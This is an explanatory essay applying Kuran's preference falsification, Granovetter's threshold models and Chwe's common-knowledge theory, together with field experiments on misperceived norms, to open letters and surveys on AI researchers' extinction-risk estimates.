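# Preference Falsification, Common Knowledge and Open Letters on AI Extinction Risk

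## Why people hide an opinion and what makes them stop

Preference falsification means misrepresenting one's views or wishes in public for fear of social or professional consequences. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term in the 1980s and used it to explain how governments that looked secure to everyone could collapse within months.

The idea applies to artificial intelligence because some AI researchers have said that colleagues fear the technology could cause human extinction but avoid saying so in public. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers, public figures and employees of AI companies signed several short statements about that danger. It is an open question whether the statements helped make a slowdown or a ban something an official could seriously propose, and any answer has to start with why people keep such a worry to themselves.

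People can hide a worry that most of their group shares. Suppose most people in a laboratory think their field is heading for disaster. Each of them hears nobody mention it, concludes that the worry is rare, and so keeps quiet, which leads the others to the same conclusion. This can happen without anyone organising it or lying with any skill. A visitor who asked around would report that the laboratory was calm, and the people who work there would agree.

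### Kuran's model

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, started from revolutions that almost nobody foresaw, including people with strong reasons to foresee them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy ended, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest. Lenin told an audience in Switzerland in early 1917 that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion. Historians easily found causes for these revolutions afterwards, and Kuran wanted to know why events so easy to explain in hindsight were so hard to foresee.

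His answer is a model of one person's choice about what to say. Picture a society with a government and an opposition, and place every political position on a line from 0 (the government's) to 1 (the opposition's). A person's private preference, *x*, is the position she would take in a secret ballot. Her public preference, *y*, is the one she conveys to others. She picks *y* to get the most out of two things added together:

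V = R(*y*) + N(*y*, given *x*)

R is reputation, the rewards and punishments that come with being known for a position. N is integrity, the satisfaction a person gets from saying what she thinks, which shrinks as her public position *y* moves away from her private opinion *x*. Kuran deliberately left out a term for whether the country ends up better governed, because one ordinary person's declaration changes the outcome so little that she treats the outcome as given.

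The reputational reward for backing a side grows with the number of people who already back it. Write *S* for the share of people she expects to side openly with the opposition, F(*S*) for the reputational reward of joining them, and f(1 − *S*) for the reward of staying with the government. She then comes out for the opposition when

F(*S*) + N(*x*) > f(1 − *S*) + N(1 − *x*)

or, with the terms moved around, when the relief of speaking honestly, N(*x*) − N(1 − *x*), is greater than the reputational price of doing so, f(1 − *S*) − F(*S*). People with strong private convictions therefore cross over first, and people with weak ones wait until crossing is cheap. The quantity that does the work is *S*, which is a guess about other people. It is a close relative of what the literature calls a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe, although strictly speaking *S* concerns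 what others will say.

The model can settle at more than one level of open opposition. In one of Kuran's worked cases, everyone stays loyal if everyone expects no open opposition, and everyone joins the opposition if everyone expects that instead. The tipping point is 20 per cent. If the expected share rises to 15 per cent, people revise their guesses back down to zero. If it rises to 25 per cent, those with the strongest convictions switch, which draws in people a little less convinced, and so on until everyone openly supports the opposition. Nobody's private opinion has to change. This process, in which each new speaker makes it easier for the next to speak, is called a preference cascade.

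Kuran considers three changes that might push a society over such a point. Proof that many people have been hiding their views can do it, by raising *S*. A fall in the risk of speaking can do it too. He notes that the Shah had recently given the press more freedom, and that the French crown had lost much of its will to repress. But a shift in private opinion cannot do it alone. In another of his cases, a fifth of the population holds the most extreme anti-government preference possible, and still nobody speaks, because each would be the only one speaking. Even a dramatic revelation about hidden opinion will not start anything if too few people privately want change, because there is then no second resting point to reach.

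Both results matter for AI. If Kuran is right, new evidence of danger could persuade many researchers without changing the public conversation much. A signed letter could set off a cascade only among people who were already worried.

Kuran also gives people different weights. A lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in an isolated region, so a small but influential share of the population can carry out a revolution. In his account, the job of leaders is to publicise hidden discontent. A leader need not know how private opinion is distributed. Like an entrepreneur with an untested product, he only has to sense that there is demand, then find out how much by selling. The description also fits someone who drafts an open letter and starts telephoning possible signatories.

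Kuran's model fits AI researchers less well in how it treats silence. He assumes that people who back neither side earn no reputational reward, which he calls an extreme simplification, and that everyone ends up choosing a side. Iranians under the Shah often did have to show loyalty. Most politically significant Iranians rushed to join his new party, and many privately resented it. A machine-learning researcher, by contrast, can usually publish papers without discussing extinction risk.

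Kuran later applied the same reasoning to Eastern Europe and developed it at book length in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). The East European case supports his theory partly because he had presented the 1989 paper in March 1988, well before the Berlin Wall fell. *Positive feedback in collective mobilization* recounts how the number of protesters in East Germany then grew from hundreds to millions within months. Still, the theory is hard to disprove, because it holds that the crucial opinions stay hidden until they matter. Any sudden change of public tone can look like a cascade afterwards, so applying the theory to a particular episode requires evidence about private opinion from before the change. The theory also doesn't imply that cascades are common. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) describes computer simulations built to test Kuran's explanation of why they are possible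 but rare.

### What a quiet profession may be hiding

Public calm has several possible causes, and preference falsification is only one of them.

Unlike preference falsification, which is a behaviour, pluralistic ignorance is a state of belief in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. *Rational Ritual* (2001), a book on public ceremonies by the political scientist Michael Chwe, cites a 1972 survey in which 15 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72 per cent believed that most whites in their area favoured it. So at least 57 per cent did not favour segregation but believed that most whites in their area did. Falsification can produce a misjudgement like this, but so can a lack of contact or an assumption that other people's views have not changed.

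People can also keep up a pretence without being mistaken about anything. Chwe retells the story of an accountant whose colleagues and boss all knew that she was a lesbian. When the office went to the theatre, she still brought a male escort, and her partner stayed at home.

A researcher who has never thought about extinction isn't falsifying a preference, because he has no view to hide. If he signs a letter after reading it, the letter has persuaded him. Another researcher may hold a firm view and not state it because nobody asked, because she considers it outside her competence, or because she has a grant application due. On the strict definition, her silence is falsification only if others take it for agreement and she lets them do so to avoid the consequences of correcting them.

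The evidence that would separate these is not exotic, though much of it has to exist before the public change happens.

| Condition | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Preference falsification | The same people give different answers in confidence and under their own names, and the gap is widest where speaking costs most |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Asked to guess how many colleagues share a view, people guess badly, and in the same direction |
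| Plain ignorance | Private answers are vague or absent beforehand and change once people meet the argument |
| Ordinary silence | People state the view readily when someone asks, with their names attached |

An anonymous questionnaire is the obvious way to measure the gap between what people say in private and what they say in public, but people who fear exposure may not trust it. A list experiment partly avoids this problem. Half of the respondents get a list of harmless statements, the other half get the same list with the sensitive statement added, and everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the two averages gives the share who hold the sensitive view, without any individual revealing whether they hold it.

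Testimony after the event is much weaker evidence. Kuran points out that once a revolution has succeeded, people have reason to exaggerate their part in it and to backdate their loss of faith in the old order. People in any profession face the same temptation once a worry has become respectable. Somebody who says in 2026 that he was privately alarmed in 2021 may well be telling the truth, but a private message from 2021 would be stronger evidence.

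### Ten researchers

Kuran's tipping point depends on how convictions and fears are distributed within a group. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had isolated this feature a decade earlier in a model simple enough to run by hand. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the perceived benefits of acting begin to exceed the perceived drawbacks. His main example is a crowd of a hundred people who might riot, but he meant the model for any yes-or-no choice whose drawbacks depend on how many others make it, including strikes and votes.

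The same model works with ten researchers who are all privately convinced that their field is risking catastrophe. There is one researcher at each threshold from 0, who will speak whatever the others do, to 9, who will speak only after all the others have. When the researcher at 0 gives an interview, the researcher at 1 speaks too. Those two are enough for the researcher at 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

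If the researcher whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the process stops after one speaker. The researcher at 0 still gives her interview, but everyone else needs at least two colleagues to have spoken, and only one has.

The two groups are nearly identical. Their thresholds add up to 45 and 46, and all twenty people hold the same private opinion. Granovetter imagined that newspapers would describe one of his crowds as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker break a window. If the crowds were researchers, the newspapers would describe a profession warning of danger in the first case and a lone eccentric ignored by her colleagues in the second. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals are like from what a group does.

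He wrote the process as an equation, r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the proportion who have acted by time t and F(x) is the proportion whose thresholds are at or below x. The proportion acting stops changing when it equals the proportion whose thresholds it meets. The average threshold does not determine where this happens. If ten researchers will each speak only after one other has, their average threshold is 1, far below the 4.5 of the original ten, yet none of them speaks because nobody is willing to go first.

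A person's threshold also depends on how easily they can be punished, not only on what they believe. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it, whatever they thought of the strike, because a small number of strikers in insecure jobs are easy to punish. Similarly, a junior employee may be as frightened of AI as a retired professor but have a much higher threshold. The model roughly predicts that people who are retired, famous or recently resigned will speak first. The same pattern would appear if only these people were worried, so it is weak evidence of what others believe until somebody asks them in confidence.

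One more voice from outside the ten can restart the stalled group, if they count it as one of their own, because it brings the total to two. The two researchers with a threshold of 2 then speak, which satisfies the researcher with a threshold of 3, and so on until all ten have spoken. A single prominent convert can therefore make an enormous difference or none, depending on where the gap in the thresholds lies, which an onlooker cannot see.

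### Signing together

The group stalls because its members speak one at a time, each deciding based on who has already spoken. A joint letter lets them speak at the same time. An organiser shows the same text to each of the ten researchers separately and promises to keep every name confidential until all the names are published together. Each researcher can agree to sign only if a minimum number of others also sign.

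Under this procedure, all ten people in the second group would sign. Their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and if all ten sign, each has nine companions, which is enough even for the most cautious. When the same people spoke in turn, only one spoke up. The ten who were each waiting for a single companion would all sign as well. Agreeing carries little risk, because if the number falls short, the organiser publishes nothing and nobody outside learns who was willing.

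Researchers have to believe the promise of confidentiality. If the organiser is rumoured to leak names, each of them again risks being seen to sign alone. The number of signatures also depends on who refuses. If the most cautious of the ten declines, the other nine can still sign, because eight companions are enough for each of them. But if the researcher with a threshold of 0 declines, perhaps because she finds the wording too weak, the researcher who needs nine companions has only eight and withdraws. That leaves seven companions for the researcher who needs eight, who withdraws too, and with this spread of thresholds the withdrawals continue until nobody signs. One way to reduce this risk is to write a short text with little in it to object to, though such a text commits its signatories to less.

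Granovetter's example of a stalled group may make collective action look more fragile than it is. Chwe argued in a 1996 working paper that bandwagon models overstate this fragility. In *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, Chwe (1999) attributed the models' sensitivity to their assumption that information passes only from early movers to late ones. When people can tell each other what they would be willing to do, a small change in the early thresholds need not stop the process. A confidential round of signatures is an organised form of this two-way communication. If Chwe is right, a profession full of friends who trust each other might not need a letter at all, and a letter should make the most difference where worried people are scattered across rival employers.

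### Common knowledge

So far each researcher has cared only about how many others will speak. That number is hard to predict, because whether a colleague will speak depends on what she expects everyone else to do, which depends on what she thinks they expect.

Chwe explains the difficulty with two co-workers on a crowded bus, one near the front and one near the back. A friend on the pavement shouts an invitation for both of them to get off and have a drink. Each wants to go mainly for the other's company, so each will get off only if the other does. If both hear the shout but can't see each other, neither knows that the other heard, so both stay on the bus. Now suppose the one at the back sees his companion look up at the shout. He knows that she heard, but he can't tell whether she saw him. If she didn't, she won't know that he heard and will probably stay on the bus, so he stays too. If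 their eyes meet at the moment of the shout, they can both get off, because the invitation is now common knowledge. This means that each knows about it, each knows that the other knows, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

The levels of common knowledge matter even in ordinary arrangements, as Chwe showed in the 1999 article with groups of four. Suppose four researchers are arranged in a square, each talks only to her two neighbours, and each is willing to speak if at least three of the four do, herself included. Every researcher then knows of three willing people, counting herself, which is the number required, yet nobody speaks. The first researcher doesn't know whether the one in the opposite corner is willing. If that person is unwilling, the neighbour they share cannot count on enough others speaking and will stay silent, so the first researcher cannot count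 on the neighbour.

If the same four links instead connect three of the researchers to one another and the fourth to just one of them, the three speak and the fourth stays silent. Each of the three knows that the other two are willing to speak, and knows that the others know it. In the square, each researcher knew privately that enough people agreed with her, but she still stayed silent.

Chwe's book uses e-mail to illustrate the difference between telling everyone something and telling everyone openly. When the addresses on a group e-mail are visible, each recipient can see who else received it, but blind copies hide this. He makes the same point about the 1996 Republican primary campaign, when a firm working for Bob Dole made more than ten thousand calls to Iowa voters attacking a rival's tax plan. A Dole spokesperson said that the calls matched the campaign's television commercials. The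 message may have been the same, but a person who took a call had little idea how many others had taken one, whereas a person watching a commercial knows that other people are watching it.

An anonymous survey of researchers, while it is under way, resembles the telephone calls, because each respondent answers alone and learns nothing about the others. After publication the comparison is less simple, since a survey on the front page of a newspaper can become common knowledge and correct a mistaken belief about how rare a worry is. But someone deciding whether to speak also wants to know how many colleagues will speak publicly with her. She can't learn that from a percentage, because the respondents answered on the understanding that nobody would ever hold them to their answers.

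A published list of names shows readers that these particular people hold the view, that they were willing to accept the consequences of saying so, and that their employers and colleagues have seen the same list. Each signatory also knows that all the other signatories have seen it. It becomes awkward for anyone to pretend not to know, which is presumably why institutions that want a subject kept quiet prefer bad news to come out gradually. When Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise the price of bread in Egypt in 1977, riots followed. After that, one of the government's methods was to make the loaves gradually smaller. Each customer could notice the change and remain unsure whether anyone else had. Similarly, when a worry comes out through one cautious interview every few months, each reader can notice it without knowing whether others have.

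All of this applies only to people who want to act if others act. Chwe separates these coordination problems, which economists also call assurance games, from free-rider problems, in which each person would rather leave the work to others no matter how many take part. *Common Knowledge Promotes Cooperation in the Threshold Public Goods Game* reports that people in laboratory games contributed more to a common fund when the amount needed was common knowledge than when each player knew it only privately. But a researcher who is glad to see a warning published and would still rather not sign it is free-riding, and publicity about the other signatories will not change that. The distinction also matters for governments, because a treaty that each side would join if it trusted the other poses a different problem from one that each side hopes to exploit.

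### From a signed statement to a policy

The last step is from what experts say to what politicians can say. The Overton window, named after Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, an American think tank, is the range of policies that a politician or official can back without being dismissed as extreme. A policy can have majority support in private and still lie outside the window, because each politician expects ridicule for being the first to back it. Expectations about other people's reactions keep the window where it is, much as they keep the ten researchers silent, so a visible change in who is willing to say what could in principle move it.

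Together, these ideas describe how public statements can turn private concern into common knowledge, which then makes a policy possible to discuss openly. On this account, AI researchers hid their worry until statements with many signatures let them express it together. Politicians, journalists and company executives then knew about the worry and knew that their counterparts knew too. After that, an official could raise a slowdown or a ban without looking like a crank.

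This explanation could fail at any step. The researchers may have been saying what they thought all along while few people listened, in which case the letter publicized their opinions but revealed nothing hidden. They may have changed their minds because the systems got better, and the letter reflected that change. Some signatories may have followed famous names without having been worried beforehand. Such imitation produces the same rising curve of signatures as a threshold model, in which people join because joining has become safer, not because their opinions have changed. Telling these explanations apart takes the kind of record described above, of what the same people were saying in confidence before the letter and what they believed about their colleagues.

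Even when a statement is common knowledge, people can disagree about what it means. Chwe borrows Michel Foucault's example of public executions, which the state staged to terrify crowds but which crowds sometimes turned into revolts. Similarly, a list of eminent names under a sentence about extinction can look like a confession to one reader and advertising for a powerful product to another, and a politician has to guess which reading will prevail before deciding that the subject is safe. The best evidence for the last link would therefore be an official who previously avoided the policy, now backs it, and cites the statement as a reason why backing it is no longer absurd.

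## Field experiments that told people what others privately think

If people keep quiet because they misjudge what others privately think, telling them what others think should change what they do. Researchers can test this by asking a group a sensitive question in confidence, giving the result to a random half of the group, and comparing what the two halves do next. Because the halves are chosen at random, a later difference between them is unlikely to come from news events or from people who were already changing their minds.

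### Husbands in Riyadh

In Saudi Arabia, husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives take a job, and in early 2018 only 4 per cent of young married men had a wife working outside the home. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, asked whether this reflected what the men wanted or what they thought other men wanted. In October 2017 they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same part of the city, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. Every other chair faced the back of the room so that nobody could read his neighbour's phone.

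Each man answered anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others had agreed. The closest guess won a $20 gift card. Although 87 per cent agreed, the average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men underestimated the agreement in their own session.

A random half of the men then saw a chart of their session's actual answers. Afterwards, every man chose between a $5 gift card and registering his wife with a service that sends out job listings for women. Of the men who saw the chart, 32 per cent registered their wives, compared with 23 per cent of those who did not see it.

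The increase came from men who had not overestimated support, of whom 21 per cent signed up without the chart and 34 per cent with it. Men who had overestimated it signed up at about the same rate with or without the chart. That pattern fits the idea that the chart worked by correcting men's beliefs about what others thought, although the difference between the two groups' responses to the chart was not statistically significant.

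Three to five months later, surveyors telephoned the men and got usable answers from 381. Among those who had seen the chart, 16 per cent said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, against 6 per cent of the rest, and 6 per cent said their wives had interviewed for one, against 1 per cent. Slightly more of the wives had jobs outside the home (9 per cent against 7), but a difference that small could easily be chance. The men who had seen the chart still guessed that more of their neighbours would support women working (57 per cent, against 44 per cent among the others). Even the higher guess is far below 87 per cent, so the chart seems to have corrected only part of the mistake.

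The chart might have changed the men's own opinions instead of their beliefs about other men. Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men for their own opinions again, so they could not rule this out for the minority who had opposed women working. But the estimated effect stays the same when they include only the men who already supported women working.

The men were candid with the researchers. In a national survey of about 1,500 young married men, 82 per cent supported women working when asked directly, and a list experiment put the figure at 80 per cent. It is less clear what the men told each other, because 59 per cent of the 703 men in a later survey said that their male friends and relatives rarely or very rarely talked about the subject. Men in circles that discussed it very often guessed that 80 per cent supported it, close to the true figure of 84, while men in circles that discussed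 it very rarely guessed 44 per cent. Silence may have caused the misjudgement, or men who expected disapproval may have avoided the subject. Either way, the evidence for pluralistic ignorance is much better than the evidence that men were falsifying their preferences by publicly claiming to hold a view they rejected.

The husbands' reports about their wives are hard to check, so a second experiment, in early 2020, used an employer's records. A Saudi survey company offered 291 women a day's work, either telephoning people from home for 200 riyals or interviewing them in shopping malls for 240 riyals plus travel costs. Before choosing, half of the women heard that 82 per cent of young married Saudi men thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. Of the women who heard this figure, 33 per cent chose the mall job, compared with 18 per cent of the others. According to the company's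 attendance data, 27 per cent of the women who heard the figure and 15 per cent of the others turned up for it.

### How far the finding travels

*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely reproduced the underestimate when two of the Riyadh questions were put to male and female students at King Saud University. Three further questions, about how a woman's job affects her family, produced markedly different patterns. People can evidently misjudge their neighbours' views on one question and misjudge them less, or differently, on a closely related one. The question of whether women should be *allowed* to work is also undemanding, because a man can answer yes while hoping that his own wife stays at home.

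The largest body of evidence is on climate change. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income each month to fight global warming, but respondents guessed, on average, that 43 per cent of their compatriots would. In the United States, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed about 6,000 people for *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half*. Support for the main climate policies ranged from 66 to 80 per cent, while average guesses of that support ranged from 37 to 43 per cent.

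Both of these are surveys, so they show that people misjudge what others think, but not that correcting them would change anything. In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, Andre and colleagues ran an experiment with American adults and found that correcting their guesses raised donations to a climate charity, most of all among people who doubted that climate change was a threat.

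A much bigger trial, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), was less encouraging. It tested eleven short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. One corrected people's guesses about how many of their compatriots were worried. Some interventions slightly strengthened beliefs or support for policy, but none got people to do more of a tedious task that funded the planting of real trees, and several led people to do less. People are well known to underestimate agreement on climate change, but it is much less certain that telling them so gets them to do anything laborious.

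### A stigmatised opinion in public

The Riyadh experiment compared men who were told what others privately think with men who weren't. Revealing preference falsification would require comparing how similar people behave in private and in public, which the experiment did not do. Experiments on anti-immigrant opinion in the United States made that comparison directly.

Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin ran the first experiment online in the weeks around the November 2016 presidential election and reported it in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2017). Participants could authorise a donation to an anti-immigration organisation, and they were less likely to do so if they expected a surveyor to see their decision than if they expected anonymity. This gap disappeared after Donald Trump won. It also disappeared before the election when the researchers gave participants reason to think he was popular.

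Many things besides people's estimates of each other changed in the week of the election, so the economists designed a more controlled test. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in the published version of *From Extreme to Mainstream*, recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area in 2018. Hillary Clinton had won the county in 2016 and Trump had won the wider metropolitan area, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that Clinton had won locally and others that Trump had. They then offered everyone a cash bonus for authorising a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. They promised half of the participants anonymity and gave the other half reason to believe that people in their area would see their decision on a website.

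Participants reminded of Clinton's win were more likely to turn the money down if they expected an audience, while an audience made no difference to those reminded of Trump's win. Participants who decided in private donated at the same rate whichever result they had read, so the reminder of Trump's win apparently made people who were already hostile to immigrants more willing to show it, without making anyone more hostile.

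This is the closest experimental match to Kuran's account, in which public behaviour changes while private opinion stays the same. Unlike in the Saudi study, nobody learned the true share of people who held the opinion. Participants read a fact about an election and inferred their neighbours' views on immigration, raising their estimates of how many held the opinion if the fact concerned Trump. One accurate but selective fact was enough to change what people would do in front of others. People may therefore start voicing an opinion openly without having learned how common it really is.

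The experiment also tested how other people treat the donors. The researchers gave about 1,800 Democrats $2 each to divide with a stranger who had donated to the anti-immigration organisation. The Democrats gave significantly more to a stranger who had donated publicly where Trump had won than to one who had done so where Clinton had won. If the donation had been private, the local winner made no difference. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that a person surrounded by Trump voters may have donated to please them, so the donation is weaker evidence of what he believes.

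The same reasoning applies to an open letter. As an opinion becomes more popular, expressing it becomes less risky and reveals less about the person. The tenth signature on an unfashionable letter is good evidence that the signatory means it, but after a thousand people have signed, readers may wonder whether the next one is going along with colleagues.

### When more company keeps people at home

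All of this fits the threshold model, in which people become more willing to act as more others do. Economists call such actions strategic complements. They call actions strategic substitutes when a person is less willing to act if she expects more people to do so.

Both can be written with one quantity. Let D(*n*) be what a person gains by joining in instead of staying away, when she expects *n* others to join. It equals the benefits of joining minus the costs:

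D(*n*) = V(*n*) − C(*n*)

The actions are complements if D rises with *n* and substitutes if it falls. Both terms can grow with the size of a crowd. A march of half a million people may be more likely than a march of ten thousand to win concessions, but also more likely to bring out the riot police. Whether D rises or falls then depends on which term grows faster. When actions are substitutes, a person has a ceiling instead of a threshold, and stays at home once she thinks enough others are taking part to succeed without her.

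*Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested an assumption behind most earlier models of protest, that people are more likely to protest when they expect others to. Hong Kong's democrats marched every year on 1 July, the anniversary of the handover to China, so the researchers could plan a survey around the march. A week before the 2016 march, they asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go and what share of the other survey participants they thought planned to. The true share was 17 per cent, and the day before the march the researchers told this to a random two-thirds of the students. Two weeks after the march they asked who had gone, and 1,234 students completed all three stages.

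Unlike the Saudi husbands, the students were right on average. Their mean guess was 16 per cent, but individual guesses varied widely, so the true figure was encouraging to some and disappointing to others. Among students who were told it, those who had guessed too low raised their forecast of actual turnout by about 4.5 percentage points compared with similar students who weren't told, and those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by about 9.5 points.

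Their behaviour went the opposite way. The percentages that Cantoni and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of marchers:

| | Had guessed below 17% | Had guessed above 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Not told the true figure | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |
| Told the true figure | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more of their classmates were going than they had thought, and more likely to march when they learned that fewer were. These effects nearly cancel, so comparing all the students who were told with all those who weren't would not have shown them. Turnout was about 3 per cent in both groups.

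Only 37 students marched, and the turnout figure for students who had guessed too high and were not told the true number rests on a single person. The fall in turnout among students who had guessed too low is significant only at the 10 per cent level. But the two groups moved in opposite directions, as substitution predicts. If participants had done what they thought the researchers wanted, a common worry about such experiments, the results would have shifted towards complements, because telling people that an activity is popular sounds like a recommendation.

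The students reported their own attendance, and they might have lied. To check their candour, the researchers compared direct questions with list experiments on four sensitive opinions. The two methods gave similar answers on three of them, including support for Hong Kong's independence. The fourth was support for using violence to secure the city's political rights, which 22 per cent expressed when asked directly, while the list experiment implied about 39 per cent. The students were hiding their support for violence, which suggests that the method can detect concealment and that they felt no need to conceal attending a peaceful march.

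Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons why expecting a bigger crowd might discourage people from joining. Supporters of democracy benefit from a large turnout even if they stay at home, so a student may free-ride once the march looks big enough. Students also expected a higher risk of a crackdown at larger marches. Finally, joining a small march is a stronger signal of a person's views. The students who turned out after learning that the crowd would be smaller than they thought had more politically extreme friends than other marchers did, which is consistent with wanting to show those friends where they stood. The evidence for each reason is suggestive, and the experiment cannot determine how much each one contributed.

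The researchers think substitutes are most likely when a protest is part of a long campaign under a government that tolerates some dissent. Complements may dominate in a single confrontation that finishes either the ruler or the movement, as in the revolutions Kuran had in mind. The researchers also say the effect could reverse within one march as turnout changes. An activist who won't protest alone might join a thousand others but see no point in joining half a million.

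In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) used indirect incentives to get randomly chosen Hong Kong students to attend a protest. Those students were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political beliefs and preferences had not changed. One public act can apparently lead to another, so people who keep speaking out after signing an open letter have not necessarily become more worried.

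### From students and husbands to experts and officials

A letter about AI extinction risk concerns a few hundred researchers and officials. Many know each other's work, and some could lose their jobs over the letter. This setting differs from the experiments in several ways, some of which could strengthen the effect of learning what others privately think and some of which could weaken it.

The experiments mostly gave information to people one at a time, so it did not become common knowledge. A Saudi husband read the chart on a screen while half of the men in the room saw nothing, and the Hong Kong students learned the 17 per cent figure from an online survey. Private knowledge was enough for the husbands, because a man who wants his wife to work only needs his neighbours to tolerate it. An employee who will criticise her company only alongside colleagues needs to know that they will join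 her, and the experiments do not show whether a published list of names gives her that assurance. If it does, a letter could have a larger effect than the experimental results suggest.

The acts were also small, since participants gave up a $5 gift card, worked for a day in a mall or marched for an afternoon. No experiment measured whether an official changed position or a government changed a law. The experiments therefore provide evidence on whether people will speak, but hardly any on whether speaking moves the Overton window.

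In a profession of 300 researchers, an effect as large as the one on the husbands, nine percentage points, would change the behavior of only 27 people. Whether others would follow them depends on everyone else's thresholds, which an average effect doesn't show.

The husbands who knew more people in the room guessed more accurately, and men whose friends often discussed women's work were nearly right. By analogy, researchers who discuss extinction risk with each other, such as colleagues in one laboratory, may already know what the others think and have little to correct. Mistakes seem more likely between groups that seldom meet, as when officials guess at researchers' opinions, though this is conjecture until somebody asks them.

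Other people's signatures can make a researcher more likely to sign a letter (complements) or less likely (substitutes). Each additional name makes signing safer for the next person but adds less to the letter than the one before, and a researcher who sees a long list of famous colleagues may conclude that her name isn't needed. Since signing takes a minute, fear is probably the bigger obstacle, which suggests that signatures are mainly complements. With slower and harder work, such as drafting a bill or campaigning for years, people who see a long list of supporters may well assume that somebody else is doing it.

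The researchers in Riyadh knew both the true share and the share people guessed before they told anyone, so they could predict that the news would be encouraging. If people in a profession had overestimated how alarmed their colleagues were, publicising the accurate figure would make them more cautious about speaking, assuming that each signature makes others more willing to sign.

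## What AI researchers thought and said before May 2023

The economists in Riyadh could compare how many men supported women working with the men's own estimates of that number. Surveys going back to 2016 record how worried AI researchers were, and a 2022 survey records what some of them believed about each other. The results give only limited support to the idea that researchers were hiding their fear.

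### Answers in confidence

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016 it asked them to imagine machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run results, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 AI Impacts added a more direct question about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and has asked it ever since.

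| When researchers answered | Responses | Response rate | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% ("extremely bad") |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% (both questions) |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% (direct question) |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 10% (direct question) |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents give very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the mean answer to the direct question in 2023 was 16.2 per cent among the 1,321 people who received it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4 per cent for a version that covered only the next hundred years.

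AI Impacts published the answers from December 2024 only in September 2026. As Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group had e-mailed 19,874 addresses of people who published in six leading venues in 2023. It removed respondents it had invited by mistake and analysed the answers of the remaining 1,580. The mean answer to the direct question was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

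A small shift in answers was enough to double the median. People tend to answer these questions in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5 per cent until half of them say 10 or more, then jump to 10. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that in 2023 between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, had already said 10 or more.

Only the surveys of 2016 and 2022 show what researchers thought before they had seen the public statements of 2023. The 2022 survey closed a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so later testimony can't replace its answers as evidence. The typical researcher put the chance of extinction or something comparable at one in twenty. A year later, after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely publicised statements, the typical answer was the same. If researchers became more outspoken in 2023, it is unlikely to be mainly because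 their private estimates of the danger had risen.

New evidence did change their minds about when machines would outdo people at every task. Portfolio reports that respondents to the 2016 survey gave this an even chance of happening by 2061. The date was 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Some researchers who had never hidden their views may therefore have spoken up because the danger had become more urgent, even if it was no more probable.

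### A worry is not a wish to slow down

Kuran's model requires people who privately want a change. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may find that risk intolerable or think the estimate too speculative to act on. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. According to Portfolio, 34 per cent chose a faster pace than the present one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the present pace. Support for a much slower pace had risen only from 5 to 9 per cent. Far more respondents, 72 per cent, favoured more safety research.

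So as late as the end of 2024, a letter that revealed everyone's true wishes would not have shown a majority for slowing down, though it might now. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys used different questions, so they don't establish a trend, but they suggest that a hidden majority is a poor explanation for what happened in 2023.

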